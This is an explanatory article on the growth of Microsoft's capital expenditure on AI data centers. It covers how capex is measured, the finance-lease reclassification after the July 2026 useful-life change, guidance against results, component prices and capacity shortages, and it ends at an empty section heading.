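# The growth of Microsoft's capital expenditure on AI data centers

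## What Microsoft counts as capital expenditure

Microsoft is an American technology company that sells software, cloud computing and devices. Businesses use its cloud platform, Azure, to rent computing power, storage and AI models that run in Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft also supplies computing to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and holds a stake of roughly 25% in it. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). Azure customers can also use models from other developers, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

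All of this runs on buildings and machines that Microsoft has to buy or lease. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company puts into assets that last for years, as opposed to running costs such as wages and electricity. Microsoft's capex came to $45.2 billion in the three months to September 2026. Azure's revenue over the same months was $33.2 billion, reported Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. (The two numbers do not match up neatly, since the same data centers also serve Microsoft's other products.)

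Outsiders watch Microsoft's capex partly because it makes up a large part of chipmakers' and builders' orders. The company is among the technology industry's largest spenders on cloud computing (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Many people also read the figure as a gauge of demand for AI. On Microsoft's April 2026 earnings call, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler told management that investors were nervous about the gap between capex growth and revenue growth.

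Microsoft's headline capital expenditure figure measures neither the cash it spent nor its spending on AI. What the figure includes also changed slightly in July 2026.

### The fiscal year, depreciation and useful life

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July 1 to June 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 therefore ended on June 30, 2026, and the quarter ending in September 2026 was the first of fiscal 2027. Management has also given forecasts for calendar 2026, which covers the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027.

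When Microsoft pays a salary, it normally subtracts the whole amount from that period's profit. It subtracts the cost of a building in equal annual installments, called depreciation, over the building's useful life, which is the company's own estimate of how long the building will be in service. A building that cost $1.5 billion reduces profit by $100 million a year if its useful life is 15 years, and by $60 million a year if its useful life is 25 years.

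Through fiscal 2026, Microsoft depreciated buildings and improvements over useful lives of five to 15 years, and servers and network equipment over two to six years. Land does not depreciate. For a leased asset, Microsoft uses the lease term if it is shorter than the useful life.

Depreciation delays the effect of capex on profit. In fiscal 2026 Microsoft's depreciation expense was $34.3 billion, up from $22.0 billion the year before, while its capex was about $145 billion. Microsoft will record most of the cost of that year's purchases as an expense in later years.

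### Headline capex and cash paid

The capex figure Microsoft gives on its earnings calls is the sum of the property and equipment it received during the period and the full value of the finance leases that began in that period. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase. If Microsoft begins a $2 billion finance lease on a data center, it adds $2 billion to that quarter's capex, even though it will pay the landlord over many years.

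The cash-flow statement contains a narrower figure, the cash paid for property and equipment. It excludes assets acquired under finance leases, and it counts purchases when Microsoft pays for them, not when they are delivered. Free cash flow, which investors use to see how much money a business has left over, is cash from operations minus this figure.

The table below shows how the measures relate in two recent quarters. The March quarter figures come from Microsoft's April earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), and the June quarter figures come from its July call (Microsoft, 2026). The third and fifth rows are calculated by subtraction.

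| | March 2026 quarter | June 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Headline capex | $31.9 billion | $41.0 billion |
| Finance leases that began | $4.7 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Property and equipment received | $27.2 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $30.9 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cash paid in excess of assets received | $3.7 billion | $0.4 billion |

In both quarters Microsoft paid out more cash than the value of the property and equipment it received. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the March gap to differences between "the receipt of goods and payment". Microsoft counts a server as capex when it arrives, but may pay for it in an earlier or later quarter. So Microsoft probably spent some of the $30.9 billion on equipment that had arrived before January or was still to come. Hood did not say how much went to each. She did not explain the June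 gap, which is small enough that payment timing and a little rounding would easily account for it.

In the March quarter, headline capex ($31.9 billion) and cash paid ($30.9 billion) were close even though they measure different things, because two differences nearly canceled out. Finance leases added $4.7 billion to capex, while payment timing added $3.7 billion to cash paid. In a quarter with a few large leases and slow invoices, the two figures could easily be $10 billion apart.

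At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $26.7 billion of property and equipment purchases still to pay for, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Yet over fiscal 2026, its capital expenditure excluding finance leases exceeded the cash it paid for property and equipment by only a few billion dollars. Other timing differences, perhaps payments in advance, must have offset most of the $19.8 billion increase in unpaid purchases.

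### No separate figure for AI

Microsoft publishes no figure for AI capex alone. Its annual report divides property and equipment into land, buildings, leasehold improvements, furniture and equipment, and a single class for servers, network equipment and software. The last class had a cost of $215.9 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $132.8 billion a year earlier. Buildings and improvements rose from $137.9 billion to $182.7 billion. These two classes account for nearly all of the year's increase, which shows that the money is going into data centers, but not how much of a data center is used for AI.

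AI spending would be hard to separate from the rest of Microsoft's capital expenditure. Microsoft buys both graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and ordinary processors (CPUs), and Hood said in July that customers increasingly build products that use AI and non-AI infrastructure together. For example, an AI agent that searches a database and fills in a form needs both. Microsoft also divides new capacity between Azure customers, its own applications, research and development, and the replacement of old servers, which counts as capital expenditure even when the servers do non-AI work such as storing email.

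Any figure for "Microsoft's AI capex" is therefore either an outside estimate or Microsoft's total capex, mislabeled. The total is still informative because AI is the main reason for its recent growth, but it is an upper bound on what Microsoft spent on AI in a given period, as Microsoft defines capex.

### Finance leases and operating leases

Microsoft's headline capital expenditure figure includes finance leases but not operating leases, so it depends on how each lease is classified. Accountants treat an operating lease as rent over time. Microsoft still records an asset and a liability on its balance sheet when the lease begins, but it lists the asset separately from property and equipment.

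Under US accounting rules (the Financial Accounting Standards Board's Topic 842), a company has a finance lease if the contract meets any one of five tests. Three of them concern special circumstances: the company will own the asset at the end, it holds an option to buy the asset that it is reasonably certain to use, or the asset is so specialized that the landlord could do nothing else with it. For an ordinary data center lease, the other two tests usually matter more:

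- **Lease term against asset life.** The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life. The standard's guidance offers 75% or more as one reasonable cut-off.
- **Payments against asset value.** The present value of the lease payments, meaning their worth today after a discount for interest, amounts to substantially all of the asset's fair value. Here the guidance offers 90% or more.

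The reason for both tests is that a tenant who uses a building for most of its useful life, or pays nearly all of its value, has in effect bought it.

Suppose a data center is worth $1 billion and Microsoft leases it for 15 years at $80 million a year, paid at the end of each year. At 4.5%, Microsoft's average discount rate on finance leases in June 2026, the payments have a present value of about $859 million. That is 86% of the building's worth, below the value test's 90% cut-off. The payments would reach the cut-off at about $84 million a year. At $90 million a year, their present value would be about $967 million, or 97%, and the contract would be a finance lease regardless of the building's useful life.

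Until recently, most of Microsoft's new leases by value were finance leases. In fiscal 2026 it acquired $24.6 billion of assets through finance leases and $4.6 billion through operating leases, compared with $11.6 billion and $6.7 billion two years earlier. The headline figure therefore included a growing share of what Microsoft leased.

### The change of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the first day of fiscal 2027, Microsoft raised the assumed useful life of its offices and data centers from 15 years to 25. The announcement covered only the buildings, not the servers and AI chips inside them.

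The change spreads depreciation of the buildings Microsoft owns over more years. Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027. One reason is that Microsoft still depreciates a building on a 15-year lease over 15 years, because the lease term is now shorter than the building's estimated useful life.

The larger effect is on how leases are classified. If a new data center has a useful life of 15 years, a 15-year lease covers 100% of it and is clearly a finance lease. If the useful life is 25 years, the same lease covers 60%, which is below the 75% cut-off. Unless it meets one of the other tests, it becomes an operating lease and drops out of capex, even though the rent, the landlord and the number of servers in the building are unchanged.

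A 20-year lease is different. It used to run longer than the building's whole estimated life, and it now covers 80% of it, so it remains a finance lease. With a cut-off of 75%, the shortest lease on a new building that meets the term test has gone from a little over 11 years to just under 19. The leases that move are those in between. Microsoft does not give its exact cut-offs in its lease note, so these boundaries are illustrative. (Economic life, the term in the rules, is also not quite the same thing as the useful life in a company's depreciation schedule, though a company that thinks its buildings will serve for 25 years can hardly use 15 for the lease test.)

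The useful-life change lowered Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hood said the company's investment expectations for the year were otherwise the same. The change applies to future leases, so the whole $15 billion reduction comes from leases due to begin between July and December 2026. Microsoft will now report the rent on these leases as an operating cost year by year, instead of counting their full value in capex when they begin, as it would have under the old estimate.

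For comparison, the finance leases that began in the first half of 2026 came to $10.3 billion.

Some press accounts described the change imprecisely. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* described the 2026 expectation as unchanged at about $175 billion, but the reported number had changed while the underlying plan had not. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) described the change as spreading data center leases over 25 years instead of 15. Microsoft had changed its estimate of how long the buildings last, without lengthening any leases.

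In *Microsoft*, an investor newsletter post, techstock01 called the change an "accounting trick to lower reported capex". Microsoft's stated reason was "our operating history and expected use of these assets". In a note quoted by CFO Dive, Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff described a "minimal boost" to margins and the same drop from $190 billion to $175 billion.

The newsletter is right about the effect on the headline figure, and the timing was convenient for Microsoft, whose investors were uneasy about capex. But the evidence for concealment is weak. Microsoft announced the change on its earnings call, stated the new expectation and said the underlying plan was the same. A 25-year life for a building is also not implausible on its face.

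The reclassification also slightly lowers free cash flow and operating income, so flattering the accounts is unlikely to be the only reason for it. Free cash flow excludes principal repayments on a finance lease, which count as financing cash flows, but includes payments on an operating lease, which reduce cash from operations. Part of the cost of a finance lease is recorded as interest, below operating income, whereas the whole cost of an operating lease is deducted from operating income.

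From the September 2026 quarter onward, Microsoft's capex figure leaves out leases that it would have included a quarter earlier, so growth rates across that date understate the growth in what the company is buying and leasing. Cash paid for property and equipment remains comparable across that date because it never included finance leases.

### Commitments outside capex

When Microsoft signs a lease on a data center that is still under construction, the lease counts toward neither capex nor recorded lease liabilities until Microsoft can use the building. According to the lease note in its annual report, Microsoft had $329.1 billion in leases that had not yet commenced on June 30, 2026, primarily for data centers, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. The 2026 total was more than twice Microsoft's capex for that fiscal year.

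The $329.1 billion should not be treated as hidden capex, however. Some of the leases depend on contractual conditions that may not be met. The leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for one to 20 years. BTW Media pointed out that the sum is not current debt, cash already paid or computing capacity Azure customers can use today, and that Microsoft has not disclosed the locations, the landlords, the amounts starting each year or the share that is conditional.

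The $329.1 billion also appears to be a total of future payments, including interest, rather than the value of the assets. Microsoft's table of contractual obligations lists $443.5 billion for leases "including imputed interest", which equals the $329.1 billion plus the $114.4 billion of payments due on leases that have already begun. Adding the $329.1 billion to the $443.5 billion would therefore count it twice. Interest matters over such long periods. On the finance leases that have already begun, Microsoft owes $89.7 billion in payments, but the liability on its balance sheet is $66.6 billion. After the July change, many of the new leases will probably be operating leases, which will not count as capex.

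The same table implies that part of this money is due in fiscal 2027. Lease payments for that year total $32.4 billion, of which $13.2 billion is for leases already running. The remaining $19.2 billion must be for leases that had not begun by the end of June.

Two further lines cover things Microsoft has agreed to buy or build. Purchase commitments, primarily for data centers, stood at $194.1 billion. They include open purchase orders and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes money whether or not it takes delivery. Construction commitments came to $34.6 billion. In fiscal 2027, $169.0 billion of the purchase commitments and $29.8 billion of the construction commitments fall due. The equipment and buildings will appear in capex when Microsoft receives them, so adding these commitments to a forecast of fiscal 2027 capex would count much of the same spending twice.

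Microsoft also spends cash on hardware through the "other" line in the investing section of its cash-flow statement. That line went from an inflow of $2.3 billion in fiscal 2025 to an outflow of $19.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Microsoft attributed the $22.2 billion change primarily to facilitating the purchase of components. The outflow is not included in capex, cash paid for property and equipment, or free cash flow.

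Microsoft's balance sheet shows that money owed to it in connection with purchases of server components rose from $8.2 billion to $27.8 billion over the year. This suggests that Microsoft funds the parts, and that its suppliers owe it the money and build the parts into servers. If so, capex includes the price of the components when Microsoft takes delivery of the finished servers, and adding the outflow to capex would count the parts twice.

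## How fast spending grew, and how it compared with pledges and guidance

Microsoft's quarterly capital expenditure roughly quadrupled in three years, from $11.2 billion in the quarter ending September 2023 to $45.2 billion in the quarter ending September 2026, growing about 59% a year.

The table shows the quarters in between, in billions of dollars. The last column is the cash-flow figure, which leaves out finance leases and counts purchases when Microsoft pays for them rather than when they are delivered.

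| Fiscal year | Sept. quarter | Dec. quarter | March quarter | June quarter | Full-year capex | Full-year cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 55.7 | 44.5 |
| 2025 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 24.2 | 88.2 | 64.6 |
| 2026 | 34.9 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 145.3 | 115.9 |
| 2027 | 45.2 | | | | | |

The quarterly figures come from Hood's remarks on Microsoft's earnings calls. For fiscal 2026, the first-quarter figure is from the October call (Microsoft, 2025) and the second-quarter figure is from the January call (Microsoft, 2026). The full-year capex figures are sums of the rounded quarterly figures.

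Capex grew 58% in fiscal 2025 and 65% in fiscal 2026, while cash paid grew 45% and then 79%. Most of the difference arises because cash paid was only 73% of capex in fiscal 2025, compared with about 80% in fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, so the 79% is measured from an unusually low base. Over the two years together, both measures grew 2.6-fold.

Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. Capex has fallen twice from one quarter to the next since September 2023, both times in the March quarter. In January 2026 Hood forecast the second fall and attributed it to normal variability in construction and the timing of finance leases. Leases accounted for $2.0 billion of the $5.6 billion drop. The rest came from a fall in the property and equipment Microsoft received, from $30.8 billion to $27.2 billion. Cash paid for property and equipment rose by $1 billion between the same two quarters.

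Some commentators combine the two measures and get a growth rate that fits neither. *微软，开始收租了* (智远同学, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, described a sixfold rise in three years. Its $64.6 billion for fiscal 2025 is cash paid, while its $190 billion is a forecast of headline capex for calendar 2026. Its starting figure, $32 billion for fiscal 2024, matches neither measure. The $190 billion forecast is 3.4 times headline capex for fiscal 2024.

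### September 2026 on both measures

Microsoft's spending growth in the September 2026 quarter depends on the measure used. Capex was 30% higher than a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Cash paid rose 103% over the same period to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

Microsoft attributed the gap to payment timing and a smaller share of finance leases. In the year-earlier quarter, September 2025, finance leases made up $11.1 billion of the $34.9 billion of capex. Microsoft received the other $23.8 billion as property and equipment but paid only $19.4 billion in cash. The cash figure for the September 2026 quarter is therefore being compared with a very low one.

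Compared with the June 2026 quarter, the two measures agree: each rose about 10%.

The 30% rise is probably too low a measure of how fast Microsoft is adding capacity, because the longer useful life for buildings took some leases out of capex from July 2026. Microsoft has not said how much of that effect fell in the September quarter. If half of the $15 billion reduction expected for July to December fell in that quarter, capex on the old basis would have been about $52.7 billion, up 51%.

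### The $80 billion pledge

A company can word a public pledge however it likes and does not have to report on it afterwards. Guidance is a forecast given to investors, usually of a figure the company will later publish, so anyone can compare the forecast with the result.

Microsoft made its best-known pledge on January 3, 2025, in the blog post *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote that in fiscal 2025 Microsoft was "on track to invest approximately $80 billion to build out AI-enabled datacenters". He said more than half of that investment would be in the United States.

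Half the fiscal year was over when Smith's post appeared, and Microsoft's capex for that half came to $42.6 billion, a pace of about $85 billion a year. "On track" was therefore a fair description, and the post was less a promise of new money than many readers thought.

Microsoft's capex for fiscal 2025 totaled $88.2 billion. That total includes offices and replacements for old servers, so it can't be compared directly with the $80 billion Microsoft pledged for AI-enabled data centers. To meet the pledge, Microsoft would have had to spend 91% of its capex on those data centers. That is possible if "AI-enabled" covers any data center with some AI chips in it, but unlikely if it means buildings designed for AI. Smith did not define the term in his post.

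Smith also did not say what counts as investing. If he meant cash paid, Microsoft fell short, since it paid $64.6 billion for all property and equipment. If he meant to include operating leases, the total is more than $88.2 billion. The US share is also hard to check, because the earnings calls don't break down capex by country.

### Guidance for fiscal 2026

Microsoft first told investors that capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. On a call in October 2025, Hood said "we now expect the FY26 growth rate to be higher than FY25". She cited accelerating demand and a growing backlog of contracted revenue, and said Microsoft was increasing spending on GPUs and CPUs. She also told an analyst that she had expected capacity to catch up with demand, but that it had not.

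The new forecast was narrowly right. If capex had grown 58% again, as it did in fiscal 2025, it would have reached about $140 billion in fiscal 2026. It reached $145.3 billion. Hood had attributed roughly $5 billion of the June quarter's expected capex to higher component prices, which is nearly all of the difference. Without that $5 billion, capex would have grown about 59%.

Hood also gives guidance for the next quarter on each call, sometimes as a number and sometimes only as a direction.

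| Quarter | Guidance one quarter earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $30 billion | $34.9 billion |
| December 2025 | Higher than $34.9 billion | $37.5 billion |
| March 2026 | Lower than $37.5 billion | $31.9 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $40 billion | $41.0 billion |
| September 2026 | Over $50 billion | $45.2 billion |
| December 2026 | Over $50 billion | Not yet reported |

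Four of the five results so far are consistent with the guidance, but guidance such as "over $30 billion" is easy to meet because it sets no upper limit. CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, called the September 2025 result "in line" with the forecast even though it was almost $5 billion above the floor. A year later Microsoft missed its floor by almost $5 billion. Anyone who treats the guidance figure as a central estimate should allow for an error of about $5 billion in either direction.

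### The forecast for calendar 2026

Microsoft put its capex for calendar 2026 at about $190 billion in April, $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The first reduction came from accounting and the second from late deliveries, not from cuts to the plan.

The April figure implied that spending would climb steeply. Microsoft had recorded $31.9 billion in the March quarter and expected a little over $40 billion in the June quarter, which left about $118 billion for the second half of the year. On the April call, Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated the second-half total at about $120 billion and asked whether Microsoft could spend that much given component shortages. Hood said she felt "quite good" about working through the physical limits, and that much of the increase would go to processors and storage that Microsoft could install fairly quickly.

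By October the implied figure for the second half had fallen to $97 billion. Of the $21 billion difference:

- **$15 billion was the July reclassification of leases.**
- **$5 billion was the October reduction.** 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), citing Business Insider, linked it to contracts for GPU capacity that had slipped into the first half of calendar 2027.
- **About $1 billion was timing within the year.** The June quarter came in at $41.0 billion, slightly above the $40 billion floor.

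Only the $5 billion reflects computing capacity that will arrive later than Microsoft planned. Under the lease rules that applied in April, the October forecast would be about $185 billion.

That adjustment changes the apparent trend. Microsoft's quarterly capex figures add up to $75.6 billion for calendar 2024 and $118.0 billion for calendar 2025, an increase of 56%. Capex of $170 billion in 2026 would be a further increase of 44%, which looks like a clear slowdown, but adding back the $15 billion of leases would bring growth to 57%.

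The $170 billion forecast is consistent with the quarterly guidance. Microsoft recorded $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves $51.9 billion for the December quarter. Hood's guidance for that quarter is over $50 billion.

### The September 2026 shortfall

Microsoft's capex in the September quarter was at least $4.8 billion below its own forecast. Herrera reported that Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in capacity that Microsoft had expected from third parties. Those third parties may include specialist cloud providers that rent out Nvidia's GPUs, according to 金融界. Analysts had expected capex of $50.67 billion, according to 财联社.

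Another company's late delivery can reduce Microsoft's capex for a quarter. A contract to rent computing power can contain a finance lease, which counts toward capex, for example if it gives Microsoft control of particular machines for most of their working life. If those machines arrive three months late, their full value moves to a later quarter's capex. Microsoft's remark about a smaller share of finance leases fits this explanation, though the company has not published a breakdown of the shortfall.

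The delay also appears to be longer than one quarter. Microsoft's July forecast for the year left about $52 billion for the December quarter, assuming it spent $50 billion in the September quarter, the minimum it had forecast. In October it lowered the annual forecast from $175 billion, which left almost exactly the same amount for the December quarter. If Microsoft had expected the late capacity to arrive by the end of December, it would have raised the December figure and kept the annual one unchanged.

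The published figures cannot fully show whether deliveries were only delayed or Microsoft has started to want less capacity, because a postponed contract and an abandoned one have the same effect on the quarter in which the capacity was due. On November 7, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) noted reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. The review could mean that Microsoft is unhappy about late deliveries or that it wants to buy less from these companies.

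Late deliveries are the better-supported explanation for now. Hood said on the October call that demand still exceeded supply, and Microsoft kept its forecast of more than $50 billion for the December quarter. IREN, which rents out AI computing, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, EconoTimes reported. This supplier is behind its own schedule, but that does not establish whose deliveries caused Microsoft's shortfall. Capex in the first half of 2027 will be a better test because it should include the postponed contracts.

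Hood attributed the lower spending to equipment that did not arrive. Microsoft still expects to take that equipment, so the low figure was not a saving. But 格隆汇 quoted an analyst at World Trade Securities who said Microsoft had "ended the debate" over AI spending by combining faster growth and higher profit with lower spending than expected.

### Fiscal 2027

Microsoft has not given a capex figure for fiscal 2027, which ends in June 2027. On its July call, it said only that capex would grow from the year before, which is a very weak forecast. If capex in the December quarter is $51.9 billion, Microsoft will have recorded $97.1 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, two-thirds of the total for fiscal 2026. It could then spend half as much in the next six months and still report growth for the year.

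Microsoft said on its October call that growth should speed up in the second half as the delayed capacity arrives. First-half growth would be 34% on these figures. If second-half growth is faster than that year over year, capex would exceed $97.8 billion for the half and about $195 billion for the fiscal year. These totals are calculated from Microsoft's statements and are not company forecasts. They depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver on time.

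Herrera and 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, both tied the $170 billion forecast to calendar 2026. It is easy to mistake for a fiscal 2027 figure because 格隆汇 called it only the full-year amount, in a sentence that began with guidance for the second fiscal quarter. If it did apply to fiscal 2027, Microsoft's capex would have to fall by a quarter in the first half of 2027, when the company expects growth to accelerate.

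## What the money buys and why the bill rose

Microsoft's capex can rise because the company buys more equipment, pays more for it, or spends on different things. A shortage also raises spending, because the company has to buy equipment for unfilled orders as well as new ones. These causes overlap, and Microsoft has given a dollar figure only for the effect of higher prices.

### Machines and buildings

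On its earnings calls, Microsoft divides capex into short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and long-lived assets, meaning land, buildings and data center leases expected to serve for 15 years or more. The shares in the table come from the October 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 calls and, for the latest quarter, [source missing]. The dollar amounts are calculated from those rounded shares.

| Quarter | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
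|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| March 2026 | $31.9 billion | About two thirds | $21 billion | $11 billion |
| June 2026 | $41.0 billion | About two thirds | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | About three quarters | $34 billion | $11 billion |

Spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled in a year, while spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third. Much of the change in each category's share of the total comes from leases.

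Finance leases, mostly on large data center sites, fell from $11.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter to about half that or less in the March and June quarters. If all of those leases count as long-lived, short-lived assets made up roughly 75% of the remaining capex in each of the three quarters. The latest rise in the short-lived share may also be an accounting effect. If July's change in lease classification removed about $5.7 billion from capex in the September quarter, the share would still have been two thirds under the old classification.

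The mix therefore explains little of the increase in spending. Most of the growth was in machines, which Microsoft will have to replace. It has $215.9 billion of servers, network equipment and software on its books. Replacing them evenly over six years, the longest useful life Microsoft gives a server, would cost about $36 billion a year at the original prices, almost two thirds of its total capex in fiscal 2024.

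Servers also start earning revenue sooner than buildings do. A data center can take years to build and brings in nothing until it has servers. A server delivered to a finished building with power can run customers' work soon after it arrives. This is why Hood told Moerdler in April that short-lived assets were the part of the spending that "correlates with revenue".

Microsoft can also order chips later. When Moerdler asked in July what would happen if the industry overbuilt, Hood said that chips have relatively short lead times and that Microsoft could "just slow down" its buying. It could also delay construction, or finish a building and fill it in stages. When a large contract spreads delivery over several years, Microsoft does not have to buy the equipment when the customer signs.

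That flexibility applies only to orders Microsoft has not yet placed. Its purchase commitments for fiscal 2027 alone exceed its total capex for fiscal 2026, and some are take-or-pay contracts. A fall in demand would probably take several quarters to show up fully in capex.

### Component prices

In April, Hood said that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft then expected to spend in calendar 2026. That is 13% of the total, but it is a much larger part of the growth. The April forecast implied an increase of $72 billion over calendar 2025, and prices made up 35% of it. Without them, growth would have been 40% instead of 61%. (Hood did not say which earlier prices she was comparing with. The calculation assumes they were close to those of 2025.)

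The June 2026 quarter shows the same pattern. Capex rose by $9.1 billion from the quarter before, but more than half of that increase went to higher prices rather than additional equipment. Higher prices added roughly $5 billion, or 12% of the quarter's capex.

Hood said the price increases fell mostly on short-lived assets. If those assets make up two thirds to three quarters of the $190 billion, Microsoft was paying about 20% to 25% more for the same equipment. At those prices, the near doubling of spending on short-lived assets between September 2025 and September 2026 would have bought perhaps 55% to 60% more equipment. This is a rough estimate because it applies a yearly average to a single quarter.

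Memory and storage are a large part of why the bill rose. Every server needs memory chips, which hold the data a processor is working on, and drives, which keep data when the power is off. AI chips also need a lot of fast memory beside them. Hood cited higher memory and storage costs when she described spending for the September 2026 quarter, according to 陆. PC makers buy memory too, and in April Hood expected its rising price to shrink the PC market and take about six percentage points off growth in Microsoft's Windows sales to PC makers.

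Microsoft can pass on some of the cost. Hood said in July that it was selling much of the new capacity under newer contracts, whose prices could reflect current equipment costs. Prices in older contracts are presumably harder to adjust.

### Gigawatts and the Fairwater site

Microsoft gives the size of its data centers in gigawatts, a measure of the electric power they can draw. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in the March 2026 quarter and another in the June quarter.

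Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company would roughly double its data center footprint in two years, and in July 2026 he said it was still on track. Doubling in two years means growth of about 41% a year. He expected AI capacity alone to grow faster, by more than 80% in fiscal 2026.

Capex grew 65% that year. It is better compared with the gigawatts added than with the 41% growth in the footprint, because capex is spending on what Microsoft adds in a period, while the footprint is everything it already runs. Between the March and June quarters, capex rose 29%, while the capacity added stayed at about one gigawatt. Higher prices explain more than half of the extra spending. Some of the rest may be timing, because a new server adds usable capacity only once it is running. The one-gigawatt figure is also rounded, so it may hide a difference between the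 two quarters.

Building counts are even less useful. Microsoft added 88 data centers in fiscal 2026, 31 of them in the June quarter, and 24 more in the September quarter. In *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, Foley (2025) put the total at more than 400 in October 2025 and noted that the newest data centers tend to be larger. If the June quarter's gigawatt was spread over its 31 new data centers, they averaged about 32 megawatts each.

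In the September 2025 quarter, Microsoft announced Fairwater, a site in Wisconsin that Nadella said would grow to two gigawatts on its own. That is about 60 times the June quarter's average, and as much as the whole company added in the first half of 2026.

Fairwater came online in April 2026, six weeks ahead of schedule, which let Microsoft start recording revenue earlier. Six weeks is about 2% of the working life of equipment that lasts six years. Nadella had described two gigawatts as the size the site would grow to, so it may have opened with less capacity.

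Microsoft spreads the cost of a site like this over many quarters. Land and construction come early and count as long-lived assets. The chips count as short-lived assets, and they can keep arriving for years as Microsoft opens more of the site. Microsoft later replaces them in the same building and on the same power supply, so a single gigawatt of data center capacity can add to capex several times.

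### Computing power

A site's capacity in gigawatts is how much electricity it can use, and how much computing it gets from that electricity depends on its chips and software.

Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, and also designs its own, including the Maia AI chip and the Cobalt ordinary processor. In April, Nadella said that Maia 200, then running in Iowa and Arizona, produced over 30% more tokens per dollar than the newest chips elsewhere in Microsoft's data centers. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes.) At that rate, a job that costs $1.00 on those other chips would cost about 77 cents on Maia 200. In July, he said Microsoft's own MAI models got 40% better performance per watt when they ran on Maia 200.

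Microsoft's Maia chips have probably had little effect on the bill so far. The company plans to make them its main hardware for running AI across its products from 2027, with enough chips to draw several gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). Engineers have questioned the tokens-per-watt claim that led Microsoft's announcement of the next version, Maia 300, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Such figures vary with the model and how quickly each user gets an answer, so they are hard to interpret without the test conditions.

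Cobalt has spread more widely. By April, Microsoft had it in nearly half of its data center regions and expected to have racks of the newer Cobalt 200 in more than 25 data centers by the end of July.

Software improvements add computing power without adding to capex. Nadella said in July that throughput for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had risen fourfold since the start of the year. In April he had reported a 40% improvement for the models Copilot uses most. The two figures cover different sets of work, so they are not evidence that progress accelerated in the spring, and neither measures Microsoft's total computing power.

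Microsoft also cut the time from delivery to first use of new GPUs by nearly half in its largest regions over fiscal 2026. This makes capacity available sooner, but the gain is limited because the time cannot fall below zero.

Hood said in July that when Microsoft frees up capacity, it sells it within the quarter, so for now these efficiency gains add revenue rather than cut spending. In a normal market, they might let a company buy fewer machines.

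### The shortage

Microsoft has repeatedly pushed back its forecast for when its capacity shortage will end. In July 2025 Hood expected the shortage to ease during fiscal 2026, Foley reported. In October 2025 Hood said it would last until at least June 2026, and in April 2026 she said it would last at least through the end of the year. In July she called the gap between demand and supply "relatively extreme", and in October demand still exceeded supply.

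Microsoft's main shortage seems to have changed. Hood said in October 2025 that for the past few years the company had been "short the space or the power" to put chips in, and not really short of chips. By April 2026 she was talking mostly about getting processors and storage installed, and in the September quarter the problem was that other companies delivered capacity late. Space and power may still be tight, but they are no longer her main explanation.

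Microsoft has an interest in saying that customers want more than it can supply, but some evidence beyond its statements supports the claim. Azure's revenue beat Microsoft's forecast in the March 2026 quarter because new capacity arrived early, and early capacity also helped in the June quarter. If Microsoft had had plenty of idle servers, a few extra weeks of capacity would have made little difference to sales.

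### Who gets the capacity

Microsoft does not publish how it divides new capacity among Azure, its own products, research and server replacement. Hood said in April that she expected the pressure on capacity from both Azure and Microsoft's own products to continue.

Azure's growth rate depends partly on how management allocates GPUs. If Microsoft gives more of them to its researchers, Azure has fewer to sell that quarter, even if demand and capex are unchanged. Capex that replaces old servers may add little to total capacity.

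Nadella wants the equipment to be "fungible", meaning that Microsoft can move it from one customer or use to another. This is part of his case against building for a single large AI company. In October 2025 he said that each time Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that a year later he dismissed relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", though he would still take large orders at the right price. The shortage Microsoft describes therefore remains even after it has refused some customers.

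### Renting from specialist AI clouds

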